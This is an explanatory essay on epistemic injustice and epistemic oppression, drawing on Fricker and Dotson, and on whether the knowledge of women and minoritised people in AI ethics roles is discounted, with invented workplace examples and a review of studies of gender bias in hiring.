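# Epistemic Injustice and the Devaluation of Women's and Minoritised People's Knowledge in AI Ethics Roles

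## What is epistemic injustice, and what does it have to do with AI ethics jobs?

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. For example, a jury disbelieves a truthful witness because he is Black, or a doctor talks over a patient who knows her own symptoms. The term comes from philosophy and has spread to research on healthcare, psychiatry and a young occupation, the people whom technology companies employ to find and prevent the social harms of artificial intelligence (AI). One claim in the research on this occupation is that colleagues undervalue what these people know, partly because many of them are women or belong to minoritised groups, meaning groups with less power or standing in a given setting, whatever their numbers. This claim concerns injustice among the people who build AI. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed,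 2024) covers a separate subject, the injustice that AI systems do to their users.

### Testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) opens *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of her book on epistemic injustice, with a scene from Anthony Minghella's screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, set in the 1950s. Dickie Greenleaf has disappeared, and Marge Sherwood, who had expected to marry him, correctly suspects his friend Tom Ripley of murdering him. When she tells Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, he replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts."

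In Fricker's reading, Greenleaf may mean well and not realise that he is using Marge's sex to silence her. He relies on a stereotype of women as intuitive and therefore not quite rational. He need not believe it, because a stereotype that everybody knows can influence people who would reject it if asked. Marge goes unheard, and Greenleaf misses the truth about his son's death.

Testimonial injustice, in Fricker's account, occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of identity prejudice, a prejudice against someone as a member of a social group such as women or Black people. What she deserves depends on the evidence: a hearer should believe a speaker to the degree that there is reason to think she is offering the truth. Any shortfall is a credibility deficit, which one can write as a subtraction:

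Credibility deficit = credence warranted − credence given

Credence means degree of belief, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Suppose a tester tells a product team that its speech-recognition feature mishears people with West African accents far more often than other users. Her data and track record warrant a credence of 0.8, but the team lead gives her report 0.5, a credibility deficit of 0.3. If he delays launches only for faults he thinks at least 70 per cent likely, he ships the feature, though he would have delayed it had he given her report 0.8. Fricker expects prejudice to work in roughly this way. It usually lowers a speaker's credibility rather than making the hearer reject an obviously believable statement outright, and sometimes the reduction is enough to stop the hearer accepting what he would otherwise have believed.

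*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) presents a framework for auditing algorithms that uses the same gap between a speaker's reliability and the credibility she receives. Quaresmini and her colleagues call this a deliberate simplification, and the size of the gap doesn't show what made it wrong. Fricker doubts that any precise science could determine how much belief a speaker is entitled to. The decimals above illustrate the idea, but we can't expect to measure such figures in a real meeting.

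The cause of a credibility deficit matters as much as its size. Fricker imagines a philosopher who finds the man she is talking to on a medical department's web pages, and so gives little weight to his opinions on moral theory. He is in fact an ethicist who works among doctors. Fricker does not count this as testimonial injustice, because the philosopher made an honest mistake. She says the same even if the web search was hopelessly careless, since a stupid mistake does not insult him as a knower.

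The definition also excludes deliberate deceit. In a later essay, *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (2017), Fricker returned to the film to distinguish Ripley's conduct from Greenleaf's. Ripley knows that Marge has found him out, and he plays on Greenleaf's prejudices so that nobody will listen to her. Greenleaf sincerely misjudges her, so he is the one who does her a testimonial injustice. Fricker adds that a hearer can be at fault without intending any harm. She also admits a murky zone in between, where a hearer half-chooses not to take in a message that threatens his position. People who have to tell a product team to delay its launch will meet hearers in that zone.

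Epistemic injustice can also happen without a conversation. Fricker uses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in which a court hasn't updated its list of expert witnesses, so the same white men testify again and again and other experts don't get the chance to speak. In a company, the equivalent would be the invitation list for a product review.

Fricker's distinction between incidental and systematic injustice applies directly to ethics staff. Incidental injustice comes from a prejudice confined to one setting. In one of her examples, the referees of a science journal have a dogmatic dislike of a certain research method, so researchers who use it get less credibility than they should. This may ruin a career, but the prejudice does not affect them outside the journal. In another, research scientists at a large conference regarded the few philosophers of science present as out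 of touch and dismissed what they said. That prejudice is against a kind of person, but it is still limited to the conference. Systematic injustice comes from a prejudice that affects someone in work, law, politics and the rest of life. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom an all-white jury convicts of rape against clear evidence. Engineers' contempt for "the ethics people" looks much like the conference case, while contempt for women or for Black people is systematic. A Black woman in an ethics job could face both in the same meeting.

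### Hermeneutical injustice

Fricker's other main kind of epistemic injustice, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people cannot make sense of, or communicate, an important experience because shared concepts for it are missing. Her central example is Carmita Wood, whose story *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) retells. Wood, a Black single mother of two, took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. After a promotion five years later, she had to deal regularly with a professor who kept touching her, and in 1974 she quit. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could tell the official only that her reasons were "personal", and the New York Department of Labor refused her claim and then her appeal. She turned to a former colleague, Lin Farley, whose feminist group recognised the experience at once and, while planning a public meeting about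 it, named it sexual harassment. Fricker explains the earlier lack of a name by women's exclusion from the activities in which a society forms its shared concepts, which makes Wood's loss unfair rather than just unlucky. Fricker thought Wood herself had failed to understand what was happening, but later critics point out that Wood knew exactly whom to ask for help. Few doubt that she lacked the words to make the official understand, and even a patient and well-meaning official might have failed to.

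Others identified these problems before Fricker. Clanchy points to the Black feminist Anna Julia Cooper, who in 1892 blamed white men's dominance of the "world of thought" for unfair accounts of Black women's lives. Kristie Dotson, a Black feminist philosopher, has since criticised Fricker's scheme and developed a theory of epistemic oppression that goes beyond it.

### What people in AI ethics roles do

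An AI ethics role is a job whose duties include finding, preventing or reporting social harms of AI systems, whatever its title. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in such roles at eight US-based technology companies, whose work came under headings such as "responsible AI", "AI ethics" and "trust and safety". Ten were product or project managers, nine were engineers and four were researchers. Five of the 26 did the work as contractors or volunteers, in some cases because the company had not paid for enough staff. For *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2022) analysed 79 job advertisements from 2020 to 2022, interviewed 14 practitioners, and sorted the field into seven occupations. These are an engineer who builds tools that monitor systems for bias, two kinds of researcher, a data scientist, a manager,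 a policy analyst, and a director who plans how the whole company will adopt its ethical principles.

Much of the daily work is testing whether a system gives systematically worse results to some groups than to others, auditing products inside the company, and red teaming, which means attacking the company's own system to find out how it fails. These checks can require invention, because tests for unfair treatment usually assume that the tester knows users' race or sex, and companies often lack that information. One team at a social media company devised a measure that reduced differences between individual users overall, hoping that this would also reduce differences between groups. Others used language, region or postcode as a stand-in for the missing information.

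Documentation takes up much of the rest. The best-known form is the model card, a short standard document that describes what an AI model is for and how it performs, including for different groups. Ethics staff also advise product teams, the engineers and managers who build a particular product and decide when to release it. In companies with settled procedures, these teams must complete set reviews and paperwork before a release.

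These jobs have become more regular. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, the work mostly fell to individual enthusiasts who improvised. From about 2023, researchers report dedicated posts and routine procedures, and in some companies good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. There is reason for caution, because five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and 106 of the 161 studies rely on interviews, so the evidence is largely practitioners' own accounts of their work.

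The main thing these jobs lack is authority. "We had no actual responsibility for any product," one interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues. The interviewee's team had engineers, designers and managers but had to look for products to work on. Product teams could often decide whether to cooperate, and the willing ones tended to include someone with a personal interest in ethics. Ethics staff did best when they could present a problem as a matter of legal compliance or product quality. Harms that fitted neither description were much harder to get fixed.

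An AI ethics worker who can't stop a release has to persuade the people who can, so her work depends on their believing her. Fricker counts writing as testimony, and on that view an audit report can be subject to a credibility deficit, just as a remark in a meeting can.

### The claim

David Gray Widder's *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) draws on 75 interviews with people who work in or around technology. He argues that technology cultures rank ethics below engineering because they treat ethics as subjective and engineering as objective. He adds that, for women and minoritised people, this low rank "interacts with" an existing devaluation of their knowledge and work. He makes this point in one sentence of his introduction and cites one source for it, *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), a pilot study that draws on existing literature to examine the lack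 of diversity in the AI industry.

The sentence and its surroundings contain three separate statements:

- Ethics work has lower status than engineering.
- Women and minoritised people fill ethics roles disproportionately.
- Colleagues discount these people's knowledge because of who they are.

Each of these statements could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence. Showing low status means looking at how companies treat ethics work, no matter who does it. Over-representation can be measured by comparing women's share of ethics roles with their share of the technical workforce, and doing the same for each minoritised group. It is hardest to show that people are discounted because of their identity, because this requires comparing speakers who differ in identity and little else. The statements may also be linked in a direction that Widder's sentence does not mention,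 since a kind of work can lose status because women do it.

"Interacts" is also vague. It could mean that an ethics worker who is a woman gets less credit because she is a woman and less again because she works on ethics, and that the two effects add up. It could also mean, more strongly, that colleagues discount women more heavily on ethics than on engineering. Evidence that women in general get less credit would support only the first reading.

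The invented tester shows how easily these causes can be confused. Suppose a white male colleague with the same data and the same record also gets a credence of 0.5. Then the team lead is discounting the work, whoever does it. If the colleague gets the full 0.8, the discount falls on her, and if he gets 0.65, half of her deficit comes from the work and half from who she is. It is also possible that there is no deficit, and the team lead gives her report the full 0.8 but ships the feature anyway because a delay would cost too much. He may be acting badly, but he has not misjudged her as a knower, and a man with the same report would have got the same answer. Because the feature ships in every case, the tester may be unable to tell which of these happened, and even an honest account from her would not settle the cause.

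## What does Dotson's account of epistemic oppression add?

In Fricker's two main kinds of injustice, someone tries and fails to tell or understand something. Herbert Greenleaf believes Marge less than he should, and Carmita Wood has no word for her experience that an official would recognise. In papers from 2011, 2012 and 2014, Kristie Dotson examines the circumstances around such attempts. She writes about speakers who judge it wiser to keep quiet, audiences who refuse concepts that other people have already worked out, and standards under which a true report cannot count as evidence.

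Dotson develops her umbrella term, epistemic oppression, most fully in *Conceptualizing Epistemic Oppression* (2014), which defines it as "persistent epistemic exclusion that hinders one's contribution to knowledge production". Excluding someone in this sense means interfering, without good reason, with her ability to use a community's shared language, concepts and standards persuasively, and to help revise them when needed. A manager who wrongly ignores one good report excludes its author, but on this definition it is oppression only if the exclusion persists. A company can also exclude an employee while believing every fact she reports, by giving her no say in which facts it collects.

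### Quieting and smothering

A speaker depends on hearers who are willing and able to understand her, and Dotson's *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011) is about hearers who fail to do so. Dotson calls this failure epistemic violence when it comes from pernicious ignorance, which is ignorance that follows from a predictable gap in what a person or group understands and that harms someone in the circumstances. For example, a judge who has never rented a home may know nothing of how landlords put pressure on tenants. This ignorance does no harm while he umpires a cricket match, but the same ignorance does a good deal of harm when he hears eviction cases.

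Dotson's definition of epistemic violence does not require prejudice. Fricker does not count an honest mistake as testimonial injustice, whereas Dotson considers whether the ignorance was predictable and harmful. Engineers who have never had trouble with speech software could therefore do epistemic violence to a tester without thinking less of her. Dotson's wider definition covers more cases but is less useful for deciding who is to blame.

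Dotson then distinguishes two ways of silencing people. Testimonial quieting occurs when an audience fails to recognise the speaker as a knower. Dotson draws on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's account of "controlling images" in the United States, stereotypes such as the mammy or the welfare mother that make it hard for others to see Black women as competent. Quieting is more than a large credibility deficit. A team lead who gives a tester's report a credibility of 0.5 when it deserves 0.8 may still have revised his estimate that the product has a fault. If he quiets her, her report does not change his estimate.

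In an interview for the philosophy podcast Elucidations, Dotson draws a related distinction between doubting that a particular incident was racist and doubting that the speaker is able to testify to racism. Her example is a story by the law professor Patricia Williams, who is Black. Williams wanted to buy a present at a shop in SoHo, but the assistant looked her over and told her the shop was closed, though there were customers inside. When Williams told people about it, they offered one explanation after another that did not involve racism. Anyone may question Williams's interpretation, but a hearer who thinks a Black woman cannot tell when she has met with racism comes close to quieting her, and can reject each new piece of evidence she offers for the same reason.

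Testimonial smothering happens earlier. A speaker cuts her own testimony because the audience seems unable or unwilling to take it in, and says only what she thinks these hearers can handle. Dotson sets three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The content is unsafe and risky to share, because hearers could easily misunderstand it and do harm as a result.
- The audience has shown the speaker that it is not competent to take in this content.
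- That incompetence comes from pernicious ignorance, or appears to.

Dotson illustrates the risk with the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on domestic violence, which describes pressure on Black women to keep quiet about violent partners because the news would reinforce the stereotype of the violent Black man. She illustrates the audience's incompetence with an essay by Cassandra Byers Harvin, a Black writer. Harvin told a white woman in a library that she was researching how to raise Black sons in American society. The woman asked how that was any different from raising white sons, in a tone that suggested Harvin was making something out of nothing. Harvin pretended to be in a hurry and dropped the subject.

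These conditions leave out much of the ordinary silence at work. An ethics worker may hold back a finding from a manager who would understand it but punish her for it, and such a manager is not an incompetent audience. Later writers have tried to cover such cases. J. Y. Lee's "anticipatory epistemic injustice", which Eric Bayruns García discusses in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, applies to people who suppress their testimony because they expect to suffer for it on account of the group they belong to. *Testimonial Withdrawal and The Ontology of Testimonial Injustice* (McWilliams, 2024) also shifts the focus from whether audiences can hear, understand or believe a speaker to the social and political pressures on how they react to her.

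In *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Joly Chock and Matheson class Dotson's testimonial smothering as a form of paternalism, because a speaker who smothers her testimony interferes with her hearers' inquiry for their benefit and without asking them. This description fits a speaker who keeps quiet to avoid misleading her audience, but it fits the women Crenshaw describes badly, since they keep quiet mainly to protect themselves and other Black people.

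Smothering is also hard to detect. *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts* applies the idea to patients who do not tell doctors and nurses that a partner has abused them. To clinicians, these patients look the same as patients with nothing to disclose. Similarly, when an ethics worker raises no objection at a product review, a researcher cannot tell from the minutes whether she agreed or smothered her own testimony, and would have to ask her afterwards what she left out.

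### Epistemic exploitation

In the interview, Dotson borrows the philosopher Marilyn Frye's notion of a double bind, a situation in which every option is bad. If Williams keeps telling her story, she loses credibility with every hearer who finds it far-fetched, but if she stops, they go on believing that such things hardly ever happen.

In *Epistemic Exploitation*, Berenstain (2016) describes a similar bind that begins with a question. Epistemic exploitation occurs when privileged people expect marginalised people to explain their own oppression to them, unpaid and often at some risk. In Berenstain's example, a Black woman, Amina, is out with a white acquaintance, Ben, when a white woman touches her hair. Amina tells her to stop, and Ben asks why she was so rude. Amina can give him a history lesson she is too tired to give, or decline and risk confirming the stereotype of the angry Black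 woman.

Such requests often look like innocent curiosity, and some are. Berenstain does not count freely chosen teaching as exploitation, but she holds that when someone is pressured to teach, good results do not cancel the wrong. Even if Ben learns something and becomes an ally, Amina has spent time and energy that she might have put to better use, and he gets the social credit for his improvement. Berenstain finds an ongoing form of this exploitation in universities, which ask staff of colour to sit on diversity committees and mentor students of colour but seldom reward them for it.

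Berenstain's concept fits some people in technology companies better than others. A salaried fairness reviewer who explains bias to engineers is doing what her employer pays her for. A Black software engineer whose colleagues bring her every question about race, on top of her own work, is a much closer fit. The concept may or may not fit the volunteers who did some of the ethics work that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, depending on whether they belonged to the group concerned and how free they were to say no.

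### Refusing other people's concepts

Carmita Wood's trouble was that the official had no concept of sexual harassment. Often the relevant concept exists, but influential people decline to use it. Williams wrote up the shop incident for a law review's symposium on excluded voices, and the editors removed every reference to her race because their policy barred descriptions of physiognomy. Rogers (2021) retells the episode in *Resisting Epistemic Oppression* and points out that Williams understood well what had happened to her. She had to persuade the editors that she was not paranoid and that race was central to the story.

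The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus calls this kind of refusal wilful hermeneutical ignorance. Members of a dominant group keep misunderstanding part of the world because they refuse to adopt the concepts that marginalised people have developed for it. Rogers explains why this ignorance is mostly one-sided. Black Americans have often had to learn how white people think to stay safe, while white people can get by without learning how Black Americans think, and may have privileges to lose if they do.

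Dotson (2012), in *A Cautionary Tale*, calls the resulting harm contributory injustice. It occurs when someone's wilful ignorance and continued use of prejudiced concepts stop another person from adding to the community's shared knowledge. Catala (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?*, argues that this differs from Wood's case because people have produced the concept, but dominant groups keep it out of general use. An ethics team could be in this position if it has a well-defined term for a harm but the product team insists on calling it an "edge case".

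However, the 2012 paper is mainly a warning that theories of epistemic injustice can exclude the people they are meant to defend, and Fricker's book is its chief example. Fricker writes of "the collective hermeneutical resource", as if a society had a single pool of concepts and a gap in it were a gap for everyone, including Wood. Dotson objects that "there is always more than one set of hermeneutical resources available". A theory built on only one set overlooks what marginalised communities have worked out for themselves, and so excludes them. Treating Fricker's two kinds of injustice as a complete list has the same effect, because contributory injustice fits neither. Dotson includes herself in the warning, and tells theorists to expect "damaging oversights" in their own work and to keep their categories open. She thinks people can reduce epistemic oppression but doubts that they can avoid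 it altogether.

Credit for the idea of epistemic injustice is also disputed. Others say the philosopher Rachel McKinnon charged that the idea was widely taken up only when a white woman stated it. Rogers reports a milder criticism from Collins, who cautions against saying that Fricker first theorised or coined these ideas, because that claim erases a long history of Black feminist thought.

The critics are right that Black feminist work on the subject came before Fricker's. Anna Julia Cooper was more than a century ahead of her, and Collins published an essay on the suppression of Black feminist thought in 1989, 18 years before Fricker's book. They are also right that the book has been widely taken up. Catala lists law, healthcare, education, psychology, environmental policy and AI among the fields in which a literature has grown from it. It is much harder to show that Fricker's work spread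 further because she is white. Rogers says that she helpfully packaged the ideas for academic philosophy, and a book written in the discipline's own style might have done well whoever wrote it. Settling this would require comparing it with a similar book by a Black author published at about the same time, which is no longer possible to arrange.

### Three orders of exclusion

In the 2014 paper, Dotson borrowed from research on how organisations change. In 1987 Jean Bartunek and Michael Moch studied the shared frameworks that members of an organisation use to make sense of events, and graded changes by how far they disturb the framework. A first-order change brings behaviour into line with people's existing values. A second-order change replaces part of the framework. In a third-order change, people become aware that they have a framework and learn to alter it when necessary. Dotson classes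 each exclusion by the smallest change on this scale that would correct it.

Dotson explains the orders through the prisoners in Plato's cave, who sit chained in a row, facing a wall on which shadows pass. Following a single report through an invented company can also illustrate them. Suppose a firm runs comment pages for newspapers and uses an AI filter to delete abusive posts. Its fairness reviewer, a Black woman, reports two findings. The filter deletes 60 of every 1,000 harmless posts by Black users, compared with 20 of every 1,000 by other users. Many of the Black users have also begun to write in stiffer English, avoiding phrases that trigger the filter, so that their posts stay up.

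The head of product sets the reviewer's report aside because he thinks she sees race in everything, though he would have acted on the same figures from a white colleague. If he usually treats her this way, it is first-order epistemic oppression. In a first-order exclusion, people apply their shared ways of knowing badly. The firm already holds that managers should act on well-documented faults, so it can correct the exclusion without a new value or concept.

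In Dotson's version of the cave, the prisoners in the middle and on the right hold a baseless prejudice against those on the left. Everyone agrees that credible people deserve belief, but most of the prisoners are wrong about who is credible. The prejudice is hard to correct because the other prisoners don't believe the people best placed to refute it. *The Unlevel Knowing Field* (Bailey, 2014) gives a real example, the all-white, all-male United States Senate committee that doubted Anita Hill's testimony about sexual harassment and never called the witnesses who could have corroborated it.

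Suppose the head of product now believes everything she says. The engineers log the deletions as false positives and put them in a queue. But the reporting form has no category for the other finding, that authors rewrote posts in advance. It offers only "false positive", "missed abuse", "outage" and "legal complaint", so the reviewer ticks "other", and nobody reads those reports. This is a second-order exclusion, in which shared ways of knowing are incomplete. To correct it, the firm has to change the form as well as believe her.

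Likewise, the prisoners on the left can see some shadows that nobody else sees, and the common language has no names for those shadows. Dotson does not assume that the prisoners lack words of their own, and the fairness reviewer may have a good term for what she has found. Her difficulty begins when she has to explain it to people who do not share the term. This gap can last indefinitely, because the form works well for the people who designed it and they see no sign of a defect. Dotson quotes the philosopher María Lugones, who wrote that white women can ignore women of colour and find their own world complete without them.

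Dotson calls first- and second-order oppression reducible because the main obstacle to ending them is epistemic power, meaning the advantages that history and politics have given some groups in producing knowledge. Reducible oppression can still be severe and hard to end. To let the reviewer correct him, the head of product would have to give up some of his authority, and the designers of the form would have to give up categories that suit them. They may not want to, but they could do so without rethinking what counts as knowledge.

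Suppose the firm adds a category for users who change how they write. To open a case in it, a reviewer must supply evidence that the firm's analysts can measure in the logs of submitted posts, but the wording that users gave up never reached those logs. Meanwhile, the deletion rate for Black users falls from 60 per 1,000 to 25 because people have learned what gets through. The filter hasn't changed, but the firm's managers mistake the drop for progress. The reviewer has interviewed 40 users, who told her what they no longer write and why, but under the firm's standard these interviews count only as anecdotes. Nobody doubts her honesty or misunderstands her point. A conscientious manager who wonders whether the standard misses anything searches the same logs and finds no sign that it does.

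In a third-order exclusion, the shared ways of knowing are unfit for the task. Dotson adds to her cave people who move about freely and bring the prisoners food, always from the right. The prisoner at the far left is therefore the only one who has never heard a voice on her left, and her experience suggests that the cave is larger than it looks. She can say so clearly, but the others call her a liar or a madwoman because believing her would upset too much of what they take for granted.

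Dotson explains why they hold out with the ecological notion of resilience, the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it has to change its structure. Systems of knowledge are highly resilient, and people need them to be. If every surprising report overturned the standards, nobody could learn anything or even notice that something had changed. But this resilience also lets the systems absorb reports that ought to overturn the standards. In the interview, Dotson quotes Crenshaw's saying that if the facts don't fit the frame, you forget the facts. People also have to use their own system of knowledge to examine it, as the manager did when he went to the logs.

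Dotson therefore calls third-order oppression irreducible. Power still matters, and the firm would still have to believe the reviewer and add the category, but the hardest part is noticing that anything is wrong.

A weakness of this account is that an unfit standard and a strict one can be hard to tell apart from inside the firm. The firm's insistence on logged data protects it from false alarms, and some of the claims it rejects will be mistaken. In the invented case, the harm is real because the example says so. Dotson offers no procedure for telling, in an actual company, whether the standard is unfit or the claim is mistaken, and she did not set out to provide one. She says she used an allegory instead of real examples because she aimed to clarify the concept, and she refers readers to other writers for evidence that epistemic oppression exists. Anyone who wants to show a third-order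 exclusion needs an independent way to establish the facts, such as asking users of the comment pages to share their discarded drafts.

### Is the third order really different?

Dotson grants that immense social and political power might be enough to fight all three forms of epistemic oppression, but argues that the difficulties would still differ. If the firm's chief executive wants the head of product to trust the reviewer, she has to overcome his reluctance. To address the third-order form, she could order the analysts to accept interviews, but she would first have to see that the rules of evidence need changing.

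Another objection is that resilience underlies all three orders, since a system that protects the head of product's authority is also resilient. Dotson considers this more "a shifting of terms" than an objection, and she is willing to accept it as long as the distinction between the main obstacles remains.

Rogers thinks the distinction should be dropped, and separates two senses in which people might share concepts. The first covers all the concepts that exist anywhere, including those that only marginalised groups use. The second covers a common stock of concepts that everybody has to use because dominant groups do. A Black woman shopping for underwear, for example, must know that "nude" means the colour of white skin, whether or not the word suits her. Concepts that marginalised people develop lie outside the common stock, and adding them means questioning it. Yet women did this when they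 introduced the term "sexual harassment", which is supposed to be a second-order change. Rogers extends the argument to the first order. The stereotypes that lower a speaker's credibility also belong to the common stock, so correcting the misjudgement means questioning it too. Rogers concludes that all three orders are irreducible.

Rogers uses Barack Obama's presidency as a test case. Drawing on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, Rogers argues that many white Americans took a Black president as proof that racism was over. They could answer a report of discrimination by citing his presidency, so a gain in political power may have made testimonial injustice easier. A reviewer of Rogers's paper objected that one man's election did not really redistribute power. Rogers replied that the change looked substantial to many people, who stopped pressing for more, and that a real redistribution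 is unlikely while they cannot tell it from an apparent one.

Something similar could happen if the comment-page firm made the reviewer a vice-president. Colleagues might cite her promotion whenever somebody complained of bias, and the head of product could go on thinking that she sees race in everything. That supports Rogers's claim that redistributing power is not enough, but it is weaker evidence that the orders are alike. If the reviewer submitted her figures without her name, the head of product would act on them even though he was still prejudiced. Leaving her name off would not help with the interviews, because the rule excludes them no matter who conducted them. The example therefore supports Dotson's claim, which is about which obstacle is the largest at each order. Rogers concedes that the different harms may call for different skills and sees more agreement than disagreement between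 the two accounts.

A more serious difficulty is that Dotson's 2012 and 2014 papers describe the third order differently. In 2012 she presented contributory injustice as the third order, and Catala follows her. But contributory injustice involves wilful ignorance, and people often refuse a concept because they would lose something by accepting it. If so, the main obstacle is their power and their interest in keeping it, which would make the case reducible. The third order of 2014 concerns people who fail to see that anything is missing. Suppose a product team rejects the reviewer's interviews, and accepting them would have meant rebuilding the filter. The team may be unable to see the interviews as evidence, or it may recognise them as evidence but not want to rebuild the filter. An outside observer would find it hard to tell which.

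Bailey accepts the three orders and values the third for exposing what Fricker's account leaves out, but finds Dotson's treatment of change too cognitive. In a later paper that Dotson does not use in full, Bartunek and Moch compared third-order change with mystical experience and told people who lead such changes to expect anger, anxiety and a strong sense of loss. Bailey suggests that poetry, song, performance and prayer may bring about change that argument cannot. This follows well enough from Dotson's reasoning, because people judge an argument by the standards it is meant to unsettle. Bailey supports the suggestion from personal experience but does not show that it works. In the invented firm, a poem would have even less standing than an interview, though a manager who heard a user read out a sentence the manager had deleted might begin to question the logs.

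### Injustice or oppression?

Catala argues for keeping the term "epistemic injustice" alongside "epistemic oppression", although Dotson treats testimonial, hermeneutical and contributory injustice as species of epistemic oppression. Oppression, as feminist philosophers generally use the word, is systematic and follows a person through many parts of life. Fricker's incidental injustices come from a prejudice confined to one setting, but they can still be persistent and do serious damage. In Fricker's example, journal referees dislike a particular research method. If that dislike spreads to all the leading journals, the researchers who use the method lose any say in how their field understands its subject. Catala calls this incidental contributory injustice. Nobody would call the researchers oppressed on that account, so a theorist looking only for oppression would miss the injustice they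 suffer.

The argument depends on how one reads Dotson. Her definition uses the word "persistent" and, taken literally, covers the rejected researchers. Catala infers that Dotson means systematic exclusion, because Dotson connects it with pervasive harm and historical relations of power. But Catala admits she has only a hunch that the concept cannot stretch to incidental cases without losing its force. Whichever reading is correct, the distinction between incidental and systematic exclusion is useful for AI ethics, because a white man in an ethics post can suffer from his colleagues' contempt for the work without being oppressed.

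Catala adds that incidental prejudice may conceal systematic prejudice. For example, academic committees that favour degrees from prestigious universities appear to be judging quality, but prestige can stand in for race, class or sex. Prejudice can also spread from a group to whatever people associate with it, such as a neighbourhood or a kind of work. When this affects knowledge, Catala calls it second-order epistemic discrimination, which is unrelated to Dotson's second order. Davis (2021), in *A Tale of Two Injustices*, develops this idea most fully as content-based testimonial injustice, in which hearers discount a contribution because they associate its subject with a marginalised group, regardless of who is speaking. Catala gives the example of a white man whose colleagues dismiss him because he works on feminist philosophy.

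This complicates the comparison between the tester and her white male colleague. Because both scored 0.5, the team lead seemed to be discounting only the work. But if he takes the work less seriously because he sees it as a concern of Black people or of women, then prejudice against them has lowered the white man's credibility as well as hers.

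## Does research find that the work of women and minoritised people is discounted?

A company that undervalues ethics work and a company that undervalues women can produce similar statistics. Suppose a company invites its staff to propose projects. Men submit 80 engineering proposals and 20 ethics proposals, and women submit 40 engineering proposals and 60 ethics proposals. A committee reads them without seeing the authors' names and accepts 60 per cent of the engineering proposals and 30 per cent of the ethics proposals. Men then have 54 per cent of their proposals accepted, and women have 42 per cent.

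| | Engineering accepted | Ethics accepted | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 54 of 100 |
| Women | 24 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 42 of 100 |

Men succeed 54 per cent of the time and women 42 per cent, even though the committee treats their proposals equally. The 12-point gap arises because ethics proposals are accepted less often and women write more of them. Suppose the committee sees the names and, out of prejudice, accepts women's proposals at a rate 5 points lower on both subjects. Women's overall rate falls to 37 per cent and the gap grows to 17 points. Someone who knew only the overall rates might attribute all 17 points to prejudice against women, but comparing men's and women's proposals on the same subject would show that prejudice accounts for 5.

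The like-for-like comparison can understate the prejudice, though. The committee may rate ethics low partly because it thinks of ethics as women's work, which would be what Davis calls content-based testimonial injustice. Suppose that, without this association, it would have accepted 45 per cent of ethics proposals. With names hidden, men would then have succeeded 57 per cent of the time and women 51 per cent, so half of the original 12-point gap came from prejudice against women. Adjusting for subject removes that half from the result.

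In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley was sued because its graduate schools had admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied and only 35 per cent of the women. According to Ceci and Williams (2026), in *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, the university won by showing that in more than half of its departments women were at least as likely as men to get in. Women had applied more often to programmes that rejected most applicants, and within programmes there was a small bias in their favour. Ceci and Williams, psychologists at Cornell University, have argued for years that claims of bias against women in science are exaggerated, so they are taking part in the debate they describe.

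### The same application under two names

Researchers can test whether people discount work because of who did it by keeping the work the same and changing only the name on it. In *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students*, Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues (2012) sent 127 professors of biology, chemistry and physics the same student's application for a job as a laboratory manager, under the name "John" for 63 of them and "Jennifer" for the other 64. On scales from 1 to 7, the professors rated John's competence at about 4.0 and Jennifer's at about 3.3, and their willingness to hire him at about 3.8 and her at about 2.9. They offered John an average salary of $30,238 and Jennifer $26,508, 12 per cent less. Female professors marked Jennifer down as much as male professors did.

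The design suits Fricker's definition well because the evidence about both applicants is the same. The professors also reported liking Jennifer more than John, which resembles Greenleaf's manner with Marge. But the experiment can't show whether the professors underrated Jennifer or overrated John, because nobody knows what rating the application deserved.

A much larger repetition of the experiment reversed the result. In *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?*, accepted by the journal *Meta-Psychology* in 2025, Honeycutt, Lewis and colleagues ran it three more times with the original materials. About 1,100 professors of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at 55 universities took part. On average they rated Jennifer above John, though by a smaller margin than the one that had favoured John in 2012. The journal had agreed to publish this registered replication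 on the strength of its plan, before anyone had seen any results. Lee Jussim, one of the four authors, writes in *REVERSAL* (2025), a post on his blog Unsafe Science, that the team disagreed beforehand about what they would find, with two of the four expecting a smaller bias against Jennifer.

Jussim's main explanation is the small size of the 2012 sample. But chance alone is a weak explanation, because differences as large as the original ones would turn up less than once in a thousand tries if the professors had no bias. The 2012 team recruited from only six universities, which may not have been typical. Attitudes may also have changed in the decade between the studies. *A re-evaluation of gender bias in receptiveness to scientific evidence* summarises several decades of research as showing that biases exist in many parts of science but that most have been weakening. Some professors in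 the later study may have recognised the materials, since the original had been cited more than 4,500 times by June 2025. Whichever explanation is right, the 2012 figures are no longer a good guide to how American science professors rate applicants.

The replication did reproduce one result, that professors who scored higher on a questionnaire about sexist attitudes rated Jennifer lower. The average professor in the replication preferred Jennifer, so the highest scorers came closest to treating the two applicants alike.

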